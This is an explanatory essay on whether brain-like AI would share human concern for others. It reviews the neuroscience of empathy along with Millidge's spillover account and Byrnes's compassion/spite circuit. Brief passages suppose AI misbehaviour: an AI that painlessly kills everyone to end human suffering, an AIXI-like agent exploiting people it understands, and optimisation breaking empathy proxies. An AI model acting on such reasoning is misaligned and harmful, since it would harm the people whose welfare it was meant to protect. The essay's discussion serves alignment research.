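# Would a brain-like AI inherit human concern for others?

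## What "brain-like" and "prosocial" mean here

Humans can think about almost any kind of problem, and many also care what happens to other people. Both traits depend on the brain, so some researchers have asked whether a machine built like a human brain would have some of the same concern, or whether it could match human intelligence and still be indifferent to people. The question belongs to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm, but most of the evidence comes from neuroscience.

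*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) argues that evolution shaped the brain to constrain human behaviour in ways that let people learn from a society and take part in it. It calls the result a "natural alignment" and proposes working out its biological basis so that engineers can carry it over to AI. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) mentions a similar hope among people who want to copy brains in software, that a machine whose architecture mirrors the human brain's might be easier to align with human values.

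But humans also wage war and favour their own family, party and race. Mineault and colleagues concede this and advise copying selected properties of the brain rather than all of it. That advice helps only if someone knows which properties produce concern for others. Some researchers expect concern to follow from modelling others with the same circuits used to model oneself, an idea Ilya Sutskever of the AI company SSI put forward on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. Others expect it only in minds with specific inborn drives, and still others attribute it to experience and culture.

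### Three things people call brain-like

Neuromorphic hardware means chips that compute with neuron-like spikes (brief, all-or-nothing pulses) or that place memory and processing together, as brains do. An ordinary computer keeps memory and processor apart, and moving data between them takes time and energy. In the neuromorphic designs that *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes, processing elements stay idle until a signal arrives. The attraction is mostly lower energy use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* (2025) describes the way the brain processes information where it is stored as a constant inspiration for engineers who want to save energy by moving less data. We can infer very little about what a system will want from its use of such hardware. Engineers run spiking networks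 on neuromorphic chips and also as simulations on ordinary computers, as *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* (2026) explains, so a program with no concern for others could run on either.

A brain-like learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system through experience in roughly the way brains change, regardless of the system's hardware. Much current AI is slightly brain-like in this sense. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) gives two examples. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, grew out of research on animal conditioning. Pruning, which deletes the least important connections in a network, resembles the loss of weak synapses in childhood and adolescence. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) lists ways that current AI differs from brains. Large language models work on text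 split into discrete tokens, most AI models have little internal feedback, and a language model's connections stop changing once training ends, whereas people keep learning.

Whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain's structure and activity. It is still far out of reach for human brains. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish it from simulation, which matches a system's outputs without reproducing their internal causes. In their example of a simulation, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory absent from the diary, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A faithful emulation should start out with whatever concern for others, and whatever spite, the original person had.

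Brain-like learning algorithms are the hard case, because engineers could copy how a brain learns and leave out whatever makes it care about others. They are also the case most discussed in AI safety. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) might one day use the brain's principles of learning. His *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) describes the brain as running a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software.

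No agreed test settles when a system is brain-like. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes one. Researchers choose a measure of how far apart two sets of neural or behavioural responses are, then use it to compare the brains in a sample with one another and the model with each brain. The model passes on that measure if it is no further from the brains than they are from one another. Models of the part of monkey cortex that handles object recognition already reach about 90% of the level set by comparing one animal with another, but models of the monkey's dorsomedial frontal cortex fall far short. Biological realism does not guarantee a good score, since spiking networks often predict neural responses worse than less realistic designs. Passing the test for one brain region also would not show whether a system has motives, since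 even a perfect model of visual cortex need not have any.

### The parts of empathy

"Empathy" refers to several things that can occur separately. Suppose a woman sees a colleague grab a hot pan handle.

Emotional contagion is coming to feel or show a state because someone else is in it, without recognizing that the feeling started in them. For example, a person may flinch and feel alarmed because someone nearby is alarmed, before she has taken in what happened. *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025) treats contagion as a precursor of empathy, present in young children and many animals.

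Her brain may also represent his burn with some of the circuits it would use for a burn on her own hand. Empathetic simulation means representing another person's feelings in this way, whatever the motive, if any. Singer defines empathy more narrowly. The observer must have a feeling that resembles the other person's and comes from observing or imagining that person's state, and must know where the feeling came from.

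Mentalizing is working out what another person believes, wants or feels. The woman might infer that her colleague thought the burner was off, and that he is embarrassed and doesn't want a fuss. She could work this out over the phone an hour later and feel nothing. Singer's group built a video task that measures empathy and mentalizing in the same person. The two abilities engaged separate brain networks, and people strong in one were not reliably strong in the other.

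Prosocial motivation is wanting another's welfare to improve, as when the woman wants his hand to stop hurting. Psychologists usually call this compassion or empathic concern, and *Virtual reality perspective-taking increases cognitive empathy for specific others* (2018) defines empathic concern as an emotionally tinged motivation to increase another's welfare. The two people's feelings need not match. In this example, he is in pain and she is worried.

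Prosocial behaviour is action that benefits another, whatever its motive. If a man burns his hand at work and a colleague holds it under the cold tap, her action is prosocial whether she cares about him, knows the boss is watching, or wants him to stop making noise. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) also defines prosociality by actions that benefit others, which suits research on rats because they can't report their motives.

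Sharing another person's pain can get in the way of helping, because someone who feels bad enough may leave the room. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* (2007) classes this as personal distress, an unpleasant state that leads to a self-oriented reaction. In one training study that Singer describes, practicing empathy made participants feel worse when they watched emotional videos. Practicing compassion then returned their negative feelings to baseline and increased their positive ones.

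A torturer in the kitchen needs mentalizing to know what his victim fears. Empathetic simulation helps him judge how much a burn hurts, and he may wince at the scream, which is contagion. None of this makes him want the victim to feel better. Ordinary spite works in a similar way. A reader commenting on *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a 2023 essay by Beren Millidge, pointed out that in schadenfreude people feel happy when they see someone unhappy, and in envy they feel unhappy when they see someone happy.

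Brain imaging loosely fits this. *Witnessing hateful people in pain modulates brain activity* (2013) compared responses to hateful and likable people in pain. Watching the hateful people produced more activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), two areas that respond to one's own pain, and in the dorsal striatum, which is involved in reward. The viewers may have registered the pain and enjoyed it, but they may also have been paying closer attention to people they disliked. Psychopathy is only a partial match for the torturer, because people with psychopathy can still mentalize but are less inclined than the torturer to share others' feelings. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* (2020) covers an experiment in which people with psychopathy imagined others in pain. Activity rose in their ventral striatum, but the areas usually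 active in empathy for pain did not respond.

### A short map of the brain

| Part | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cortex | The folded outer sheet | Learns to perceive, plan and model the world, other people included |
| Anterior insula | Front part of a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain | Tracks bodily states; responds to one's own and others' pain |
| Anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) | The brain's inner surface, towards the front | Responds to one's own and others' pain and to many other salient events |
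| Amygdala | Deep in the temporal lobe, behind the temple | Learns what predicts threat or reward |
| Striatum, including the nucleus accumbens | Beneath the cortex; the accumbens is at the lower front | Helps select actions by their expected reward; the accumbens is important for motivation |
| Hypothalamus | A small region at the brain's base | Holds inborn circuits for drives such as hunger, mating and parenting |
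| Brainstem | The stalk that joins brain and spinal cord | Runs reflexes, breathing and arousal; relays pain signals |
| Dopamine system | Cells at the top of the brainstem, with fibres to the striatum and cortex | Sends out signals that adjust learning and effort |

Labels vary between papers. Singer calls the area that responds to others' pain the "anterior middle cingulate cortex", while *Research progress on the mechanisms of pain empathy* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "ACC" when describing the same early experiment.

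Byrnes sorts these parts into two groups in *Two subsystems* (2026), a chapter of the same series on brain-like AGI. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, makes up over 90% of the brain, and acquires its content within a lifetime. The steering subsystem, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds genetically specified reactions and drives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning subsystem to an artificial neural network that starts with random settings. Many evolutionary psychologists would reject that comparison because they think the cortex has much inborn content.

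### Reward functions and learnt reward models

A reward function is the rule that produces the signals a learner is trained to increase or avoid. In software, it can be a few lines of code that take in what just happened and return a number. Byrnes's examples from the brain are that pain is bad and that eating when hungry is good. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* places the rule mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A programmer who builds a brain-like learner has to choose a reward function, because the learning algorithm doesn't determine one.

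The rule itself can be very crude. It might return −10 for a burn and have no means of recognizing a pan. Avoiding the pan beforehand takes a second component, a learnt reward model, which is a learned predictor of how rewarding a situation will be. In its simplest form it corrects itself after each experience:

new prediction = old prediction + *a* × (reward received − old prediction)

Here *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. If *a* is one half and a burn counts as −10, a prediction of 0 for touching a hot pan falls to −5 after one burn and −7.5 after a second. If the next touch is harmless, the prediction rises to −3.75. Dopamine cells appear to signal something close to the difference inside the brackets.

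Real predictors, in brains and in AI, don't keep a separate entry for each object. They predict from features such as glowing metal or rising steam, so they also return an answer for situations the learner has never met. A child who has burned a hand on a pan will hesitate at a glowing stove ring. The reward function has issued nothing in that case, and the hesitation comes wholly from the learnt model. (Specialists often say "value function" when the prediction covers all future reward and not just the next instalment.)

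### What each kind of evidence can establish

Much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. In an early experiment on empathy for pain, Singer and colleagues scanned people while they received a painful stimulus to the hand and while they knew that someone else was receiving one. The anterior insula and the cingulate area responded in both conditions. But a brain region holds millions of cells, and the scan cannot show whether the same neurons responded each time or two intermingled groups did. fMRI is also correlational, so it cannot show whether a region is active because it produces concern, because it registers pain, or because something important has happened. Electroencephalography (EEG), which reads voltages at the scalp, measures timing much more precisely than fMRI but location less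 precisely.

Recording from single cells can separate intermingled groups of neurons. Researchers insert electrodes that pick up individual neurons, hundreds to thousands at a time with current arrays. Liu and colleagues cite recordings from the rat ACC in which some neurons became more active when the rat saw another animal in pain. If one of these neurons also fires when the rat itself is in pain, the two responses overlap in a single cell. It would still be unclear whether the rat's behavior depends on that neuron. The method needs surgery, so human recordings are rare and come mostly from patients.

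If an ability disappears after a lesion to a brain area, the area was probably necessary for it, though strokes and injuries seldom damage only one area and may cut fibres that pass through it. In animals, drugs can silence an area temporarily. Mice that live with a mouse in chronic pain become more sensitive to pain, and in work that Liu and colleagues review, a drug that inhibited the insula prevented this. This is good evidence that the insula is needed for one form of contagion, but it doesn't bear on wanting to help.

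Optogenetics, the most precise tool, makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off within milliseconds. The experimenter can test whether a behaviour depends on these cells by switching them off, and whether their activity is enough to produce it by switching them on. In mice, suppressing the pathway from the ACC to the nucleus accumbens reduced the behavioural signs of sharing another mouse's pain. The technique is largely confined to animals, and light can drive cells in patterns that never occur naturally.

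All the animal methods are also limited because they measure only behaviour. Contagion studies typically count how long an animal freezes, and helping studies count opened doors or pressed levers. Experimenters have to use controls to infer motive. In one task that Charron and colleagues describe, a rat chose between a compartment that fed only itself and one that also fed a second rat behind a perforated wall. Rats preferred the shared option when the partner was alive, but not when it was a toy. This rules out a simple liking for that compartment, but the rats may have wanted company while eating more than they wanted the other rat fed.

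## The view that caring follows from modelling others as oneself

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that AI companies had all fixed on building an AI that improves itself. He said it would be better to build one that cares about sentient life, meaning anything that can feel. In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that this may be easier than building an AI that cares about humans alone, "because the AI itself will be sentient". He pointed to mirror neurons and to people's empathy for animals. He thinks this empathy emerges because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he called the most efficient thing to do.

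Wincing at a stranger's injured dog would have given people little evolutionary advantage. If they wince anyway, their concern may be a side effect of a circuit that serves other purposes, and a similar circuit in an AI might produce concern for people. The premise about sentience is harder to assess, since there is no agreed way to check whether a machine feels anything. But the argument may not need that premise, because a system for which some states are good and others bad could reuse the same circuit whether or not it feels.

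Patel objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so an AI that cares about all of them might give humans little weight. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion and asked only that companies keep it on a short list of ideas. He also wanted some cap on the power of the strongest systems, because people might dislike the results if a very powerful AI pursued even a sensible goal single-mindedly. He didn't explain how sharing a circuit produces caring, but Beren Millidge had proposed an explanation in February 2023.

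### How value could spill over

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* starts from a problem that any brain-like learner faces. Its inborn rewards are few and simple, such as pain and the taste of food. It also learns a world model, which represents what is going on. Millidge thinks the cortex builds this model by predicting its sensory input. The model can be in an enormous number of states, and no animal lives long enough to discover the reward for each one, so it needs a learnt reward model to guess the rewards of states it hasn't met. Planning depends on these guesses because a plan passes through situations that haven't happened yet.

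In the earlier example, a woman sees her colleague grab a hot pan. A good world model compresses, so hers will store what burns have in common once and reuse it. Her internal code for "I have a burn" will then be similar to her code for "he has a burn". Her reward model has learned only from her own burns, but it responds to the code for them, and most of that code is active when she watches him. It therefore assigns a bad value to his burn, even though her inborn rewards concern only herself. This assignment of value learned from one's own experiences to similar experiences of others can be called spillover. Millidge describes it as a kind of mistaken generalization.

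A small example with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose ten features of her world model are active when she burns her hand, and her reward model adds up one learned weight for each active feature:

predicted reward = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀

Each *x* is 1 if the feature is active and 0 if it isn't. The weights start at zero, and a burn brings a reward of −10. Ordinary training changes all ten weights by the same amount, so each ends up at −1. If seven of the same features are active when her colleague burns his hand, the model returns −7 for his burn. A crab in boiling water might share two features and get −2. If her codes for other creatures shared nothing with her codes for herself, the model would return 0 for all of those creatures.

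Millidge thinks the brain wrongly generalizes from oneself to others in two places. The first is a reward model involving the striatum and the dopamine system. When it misgeneralizes, another person's pain has negative value for the observer, who looks for plans to end it as she would with her own pain, and this would be prosocial motivation. The second is a separate predictor, centred on the amygdala, which learns which situations come just before pain, flinching or fright. When it misgeneralizes, the observer winces at the other person's pain, which is emotional contagion. Mentalizing, or representing other people's minds, requires neither mistake, because any sufficiently good world model will do it to predict how people act.

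I'd expect most of the trouble at the step from a bad value to a wish for his welfare.

The −7 belongs to a state of her world model, and she can escape that state by cooling his hand, leaving the kitchen or thinking about something else. A commenter on the essay said that watching how hamburger meat is produced would probably put them off eating it, but that they like burgers and so don't think about the process. Nothing in the mechanism makes the learner keep looking at another's pain, so spillover could produce avoidance as easily as help.

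### The storage argument

To avoid spillover completely, a learner would need two versions of every concept, one for things that happen to itself and one for things that happen to others. Millidge estimates that this would take at least twice the storage and twice the data. This is a more detailed version of Sutskever's remark about efficiency.

Efficiency is a good argument against total separation, but the learner can take a middle option by storing "burn" once and adding a tag for whose burn it is. People clearly have something like this tag, since the woman knows whose hand hurts. A reward model could learn to use the tag, and the learner would then keep nearly all the efficiency while caring much less about others. Byrnes similarly objected that experience would correct the mistake, because the colleague's burns never hurt the woman. So efficiency is a strong reason to expect overlap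 in the learner's world model, but a much weaker reason to expect overlap in its values.

Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, looked for overlap in very small artificial networks. The networks learned to choose moves in a game where two characters, Frog and Toad, lose energy on rough ground, can give each other energy, and must both keep moving for the game to advance. Wyrick measured how much each artificial neuron's activity rose when Frog was in distress and when Toad was, and used the smaller rise as its score, so only neurons that responded to both scored well. Some networks contained such neurons. Wyrick proposes that a network with barely enough capacity reuses patterns, while an oversized one memorizes cases separately.

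The results support the first half of that explanation better than the second. The low-scoring networks that Wyrick lists had fewer than 1,500 connections each, which is hardly enough to memorize about six million game states. They also played worse than the high-scoring ones, so they may have learned less. The game's input used the same number for distress in either character, which made a shared response easy to learn, and the training examples labelled helping as the correct move in some situations. The study therefore shows that small networks can share codes between self and other, but it doesn't test whether a learner with selfish rewards would come to care.

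### What the account predicts

If spillover depends on how similar the codes for self and other are, people should empathize most with those who resemble them. Millidge cites findings that people empathize more with members of their own group, and more with species that share a recent ancestor with humans. An AI may therefore empathize less with people, because a system that runs in a datacentre and can be copied may represent its own states very differently from human ones. The commenter who likes burgers also worried that an AI would have no "common currency" with people, such as pain. Millidge is somewhat hopeful because AI learns from human writing, but agrees that much depends on whether the system comes to think of itself as similar to people. The prediction also strengthens Patel's objection to Sutskever, since a sentient AI should then care most about other AIs.

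Empathy should also vary in degree, because closeness does. A brain-like AI might have concern for others that is real but too weak to affect its decisions.

A third prediction is that essentially all mammals should show some empathy, and so should birds, which have a similar arrangement of simple rewards and a general learned model. Millidge notes that rats become more sensitive to pain after seeing another rat shocked, and refuse to pull a food lever if doing so shocks another rat. There are also reports of elephants and dolphins nursing the injured. Millidge admits that the evidence doesn't cover every mammal. Even if it did, it would be weak evidence for this view, because mammals also share inborn circuits for parenting, and concern that depended on those circuits would be just as widespread.

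Finally, empathy might grow with a model's capacity, since larger models may form better general concepts and apply them more widely. But Millidge adds that they may draw finer distinctions, which would reduce spillover. Wyrick's idea about oversized networks also suggests less spillover. Until someone can show which effect is stronger, this prediction is compatible with almost any result.

### Where Millidge limits the claim

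Millidge thinks that human kindness is only partly spillover. Evolution has strengthened the base response in some settings, for instance through oxytocin, a hormone involved in parental care and bonding. It has also given animals ways to suppress the response towards rivals, or even reverse it into pleasure at their pain. In one study Millidge describes, Israeli and Palestinian adolescents first showed a brain response to the suffering of both groups. The response to the other group then fell and the response to their own group rose. Millidge infers that people learn this suppression, since genes can't specify in advance who will be an enemy. That shows that people learn whom to exclude, but the tendency to exclude someone could still be inborn.

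The account also doesn't apply to every capable mind. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, considers every computable explanation of its observations and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. As Millidge describes it, AIXI can look up the value of any future it imagines, so it has no learnt reward model that could misgeneralize. It would be excellent at mentalizing and would use what it learned about people to exploit them. A practical AI could also do without a learnt reward model if its designers could write a rule that scores every imagined outcome, as they can for chess.

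For AIs that learn their reward models, Millidge suggests that engineers could use spillover as a "base signal" and strengthen it by training. In replies to commenters, Millidge said that making this signal robust would be most of the work, and that almost any such proxy would fail under strong enough optimization.

### The perception–action model

Psychologists had worked out much of this view before anyone put it in terms of reward models. In *Empathy*, Preston and de Waal (2002) proposed the perception–action model, in which attending to another's state automatically activates an animal's own representations of that state. These representations then start bodily responses, such as a change in heart rate, unless something inhibits them. In an earlier draft, Preston and de Waal made the same efficiency argument as Sutskever, that a brain needs fewer connections if it represents others with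 the parts it uses for its own actions.

Preston and de Waal also argued that this arrangement evolved for reasons other than helping. It lets alarm spread through a herd, keeps mothers and infants responsive to each other, and helps animals predict their rivals. Millidge calls the two theories very similar and presents as new the claim that empathy didn't have to evolve as a special ability, but Preston and de Waal had already made most of that argument. Millidge's more useful addition is the reward model, which explains why another's state would affect an animal's plans as well as its heart rate.

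Their review includes a rat experiment that bears on both theories. Rats that saw another rat receive a shock pressed a bar less often, which is a sign of fear. The reaction was stronger in rats that had been shocked themselves, as spillover predicts, since their own pain would supply the value. But it was strongest in rats whose own shocks had coincided with the other rat's. Ordinary conditioning explains that at least as well, because the other rat's squeals had become a warning. Rats that had never been shocked reacted too, though they soon stopped.

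An animal that understands another's state through its own representations can use that understanding to comfort the other or to punish it effectively. Preston and de Waal thought the choice depends on the situation and on what the animal associates with the other, and they didn't claim that the mechanism makes animals kind.

Marc Carauleanu of AE Studio brought the model to AI safety. In the talk *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*, Carauleanu argued that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, and that if it represents others much as it represents itself, it should have some reason to preserve them too and to build successors that do the same. Byrnes replied that an AI pained by human suffering might painlessly kill everyone, or learn to direct its attention to happy cartoon characters. Carauleanu agreed that this overlap between self and other would need to be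 combined with the right incentives. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues later used training to increase the overlap in language models (*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, 2024), so their method doesn't rely on enough of it appearing by default.

Both Carauleanu and Sutskever allow for inborn mechanisms. Carauleanu told Byrnes that the brain probably has special mechanisms that stop people from unlearning the overlap. Sutskever said later in his interview that evolution must have built in social desires, such as the wish to be well regarded, but that he knew of no good hypothesis for how it did so. A gene can wire dopamine cells to a smell sensor, but no sensor detects whether other people think well of someone. He had considered whether genes mark a fixed location in the cortex as the thing to care about, but rejected the idea because children who lose half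 their brain still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

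## The view that caring needs specific inborn drives

Steven Byrnes has a hypothesis of the kind Sutskever said he lacked. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (posted November 2024, revised May 2026), he proposes that a small inborn circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem turns other people's apparent feelings into rewards. The circuit can make a friend's pain feel bad and an enemy's pain feel good. Byrnes expects that a mind without such a circuit could understand people very well and still not care about them.

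### The symbol grounding problem

In Byrnes's account, the learning subsystem builds its entire model of the world by finding patterns in sensory input, and then patterns among those patterns, while the inborn steering subsystem provides the rewards. Pain and hunger fit this account easily because nerves and hormones carry signals about them to the steering subsystem, but social rewards are much harder to explain.

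Suppose an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you're stupid, and it stings. Byrnes uses this example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, another chapter of his series on brain-like AGI. Your understanding of the remark is a pattern of active neurons in your cortex, and it depends on everything you have learned about Rita, politics and the ways people hint at things. Genes can't connect that pattern to an inborn circuit, because nothing determines before birth which neurons will represent Rita. If the brain learns the connection instead, it needs a signal that marks the right answers, and that signal also has to come from somewhere. Byrnes uses the term "symbol grounding problem" for the problem of explaining how inborn circuits respond to the right entries in an enormous, unlabelled learned model.

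Byrnes thinks the wish to be liked must be inborn because children crave admiration from a very early age, even when it gains them nothing. Adults would also be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for them. The wish seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies a lot between people, and some psychopaths appear to lack it. Byrnes expects such variation in an inborn drive more than in a useful habit that everyone picks up, such as scratching an itch with a fingernail.

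These are everyday observations, and learning could also explain them. A small child whose smiling parents feed and comfort it has many chances to learn that approval is worth having. Byrnes also admits that the grounding problem may have no solution, in which case his picture of a cortex that learns from scratch would be wrong.

### Four ingredients

Byrnes's solution starts with inborn detectors. The steering subsystem has its own access to the senses, partly through the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that responds to simple visual patterns. Some detectors respond to skittering spiders. Others respond to conspecifics, meaning members of the same species, and in people these would include detectors for faces, voices and the human way of walking. Byrnes is confident that nearly all animals have conspecific detectors, because nearly all of them behave differently towards their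 own kind when they mate, fight or look after young. The detectors are crude. A spider detector will also respond to a centipede and may miss a spider that sits still. When a conspecific detector fires, it sets off what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, a quick involuntary shift in attention. (Before April 2026 he called this the "thinking of a conspecific" flag.)

A detector that needs a face in view can't explain why people worry about a friend in another city. To explain this, Byrnes adds short-term predictors, small learning circuits that he places mainly in the striatum and amygdala. Each predictor receives activity from the learned world model and learns to predict one inborn signal, correcting itself when the signal arrives or fails to arrive. A predictor trained on the jittery reaction to spiders learns to respond to the word "spider" and to the news that one is behind you,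 and its output can then set off the jitters without a spider in view. In the same way, the thought of an absent friend can set off the social attention reflex. Millidge's learnt reward model is roughly one such predictor, and Byrnes thinks the brain has many, each for a different inborn signal.

Predictors solve part of the grounding problem. Learned patterns don't need labels, because a predictor learns from experience which patterns accompany the signal, and its output goes through a fixed connection that genes can specify.

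The next ingredient is control over attention and learning speed. When the spider detector fires, the steering subsystem turns the eyes towards the spider and switches the cortex from whatever it was doing to thinking about the spider. Attention can also turn to the body, as when an insect bite itches. Byrnes proposes that some predictors learn only while a person is attending to their own bodily feelings. Such a predictor can learn which learned concepts go with real displeasure or alarm. It stops learning while the person reads a novel about a furious man, because the concept of rage is then active but the reader is at most slightly angry.

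The learning rule from the earlier pan example shows why the pause matters so much. Each prediction moves by a fraction *a* of its error. Suppose a woman sees a colleague's burn and her predictor outputs −7, but she is unhurt, so the correct value for her own state is 0. If *a* is one half, the prediction shrinks to −3.5 after one such sight and −1.75 after two, and soon becomes negligible. If *a* is 0 whenever her attention is off her own body, the prediction stays at −7 however many burns she sees. Byrnes's main objection to Millidge is that ordinary spillover has no such pause and would fade.

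The last ingredient is a brief readout of what someone else seems to feel. Suppose Zoe walks in looking stressed. The social attention reflex fires, and for a fraction of a second it disconnects your concepts of feelings from your own body. You are looking at Zoe and thinking about her, so the concept that best fits her, stress, becomes active, and the predictor for stress responds to it. A gate that opens only during the reflex then passes this response to the steering subsystem as information about Zoe.

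The link between Zoe's face and the concept of stress comes from ordinary learning. For example, people notice that they smile when they are pleased and come to associate the two, so another person's smile later activates the concept of pleasure. A reader suggested that the brain might have inborn detectors for facial expressions instead. Byrnes doubted that these could be the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

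The gate also separates Zoe's feelings from your feelings about her. If Zoe is a tyrannical boss, one predictor learns that meetings with her go badly and makes you tense as she approaches. A different predictor responds to whether Zoe herself seems tense.

This reading-out is a minimal form of empathetic simulation. Byrnes thinks even "simulation" may be too strong, because the theory requires only that the thought of Zoe activates the concept of stress. The reading-out is also limited to feelings. You can work out that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, but the steering subsystem has no inborn response to saxophones, so no social instinct can depend directly on that fact.

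Byrnes and Millidge both rely on overlap between representations of oneself and of others. Millidge thinks this overlap conveys value, so another person's pain is bad for the observer from the start. Byrnes thinks it conveys only information, and that a separate inborn rule determines whether the other person's pain counts as good or bad.

### The compassion / spite circuit

Byrnes calls his proposed rule the compassion / spite circuit. He presents it in diagrams, but a product of four numbers gives the main idea:

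reward = flag × arousal × friend-or-enemy value × the other's apparent pleasure

The flag is 1 while the social attention reflex is active and 0 otherwise. Arousal is the momentary jump in alertness when you notice the person. It runs from 0 to 1 and is larger when more seems to be at stake. The friend-or-enemy value runs from −1 for a hated enemy to 1 for a close friend. Apparent pleasure comes from the reading-out and runs from −1 for misery to 1 for delight.

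Suppose you notice that a good friend is suffering:

1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.24

The negative reward makes the friend's suffering unpleasant and gives you a reason to end it. If the same person had betrayed you and the friend-or-enemy value had become −0.8, the reward would be +0.24, and you would enjoy their suffering. You understand what the person feels equally well in both cases. This theory can therefore explain the torturer described earlier, who knows exactly how much a burn hurts.

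Byrnes added arousal to account for differences in importance. For example, he feels warmly towards both his neighbour and his boss but reacts more strongly to the boss's moods. If arousal were 1 instead of 0.5, the friend's suffering would count for −0.48.

The real circuit would be messier than a simple multiplication. Byrnes suspects that "friend" and "enemy" correspond to two groups of neurons that suppress each other, as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. Crossing zero between friend and enemy would then change the kind of behaviour as well as the sign of the reward, and an extreme enemy value would prompt an attack. Very high arousal may also be unpleasant in itself, whatever the other person feels.

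The largest gap in the theory is that Byrnes says little about how the brain sets the friend-or-enemy value, on which the sign of the reward depends. He suggests that the value moves towards "friend" for people who bring good things, such as food when you're hungry, and that many other inborn circuits probably contribute. But people also help strangers who have never done anything for them. For the theory to account for this, strangers must start with a value somewhat above zero or reach one quickly, and it doesn't yet explain why they would.

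### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Social drives 1*, a follow-up from November 2025, Byrnes sorts the circuit's rewards by whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and by whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy and not to suffer | Approval reward: you want them to like you and what you do |
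| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

Byrnes argues that the desire for approval can come from the timing of the social attention reflex, without a circuit of its own. The steering subsystem can't detect what another person is pleased about, but the reflex fires especially often when someone makes eye contact or comes over and says "hey", and at such moments that person is usually thinking about you. If the person seems pleased, you get a reward. After enough of these encounters, you want people to be pleased with you in particular.

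*Social drives 2*, published two days later, traces much of social life, including the pursuit of status, obedience to norms and pride, to approval reward. Predictors let the circuit respond to thoughts, so people can get a small reward by imagining how they look to someone they admire. Byrnes guesses that a typical person might do this 10,000 times a day. This imagined approval would explain why people often follow rules when nobody is watching.

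Only sympathy reward counts as prosocial motivation. Approval reward can produce just as much prosocial behaviour, but the person wants admiration, so how they behave depends on what their friends and heroes admire, which in Byrnes's examples ranges from honesty to ruthlessness. Approval reward also leads people to hide problems, tell comforting lies and flatter the powerful.

Even so, Byrnes thinks approval reward corrects some faults of sympathy. If you wanted only to see an unhappy friend happier, you might slip an antidepressant into his drink against his wishes. Most people recoil from that idea because, according to Byrnes, they imagine what the friend would think of them.

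### How sympathy reward can motivate looking away

A friend's suffering is unpleasant under sympathy reward, and helping is only one way to end that feeling. Byrnes compares the choice to finding litter in a park. Most people will pick up a single piece that spoils the view, but will walk to another part of the park if a dumpster's worth of rubbish covers the grass.

You can change each number in the formula in ways that improve your own reward without helping the sufferer. You can avoid thinking about him, or look at his injuries and not his face, so that the social attention reflex doesn't fire and the flag stays at 0. You can decide that he is unimportant, which lowers arousal, or persuade yourself that he is doing fine, which raises his apparent pleasure. You can also come to see him as an enemy, which makes his pain rewarding. Byrnes uses these responses to explain dehumanization, including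 people's indifference to the suffering of slaves.

Sympathy can also extend too far. Children worry about teddy bears, and Byrnes thinks Blake Lemoine made a similar mistake when he tried to help Google's language model LaMDA.

Spillover had the same weakness, since a learner can always drop an unpleasant thought. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He explains this partly by approval reward, because it's pleasant to think of oneself as compassionate. Anxiety also brings attention back to the problem, and love and other social drives may keep people close to someone in trouble. If this is right, sympathy reward isn't enough for reliable helping. An engineer who built only sympathy reward into an AI would also give it a motive to avoid finding out who was suffering.

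### How much of the theory is established

Byrnes calls his claims about the two subsystems, the grounding problem, the inborn detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about his claims on the control of attention and the reading-out of others' feelings. He describes the compassion / spite circuit as "much more new and speculative", and thinks his account of it is oversimplified at best.

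Other researchers dispute even the part of Byrnes's account that he considers firm. If evolutionary psychologists are right that the cortex has much inborn content, genes might connect social concepts to rewards more directly, and the brain would have less need for the mechanisms he proposes.

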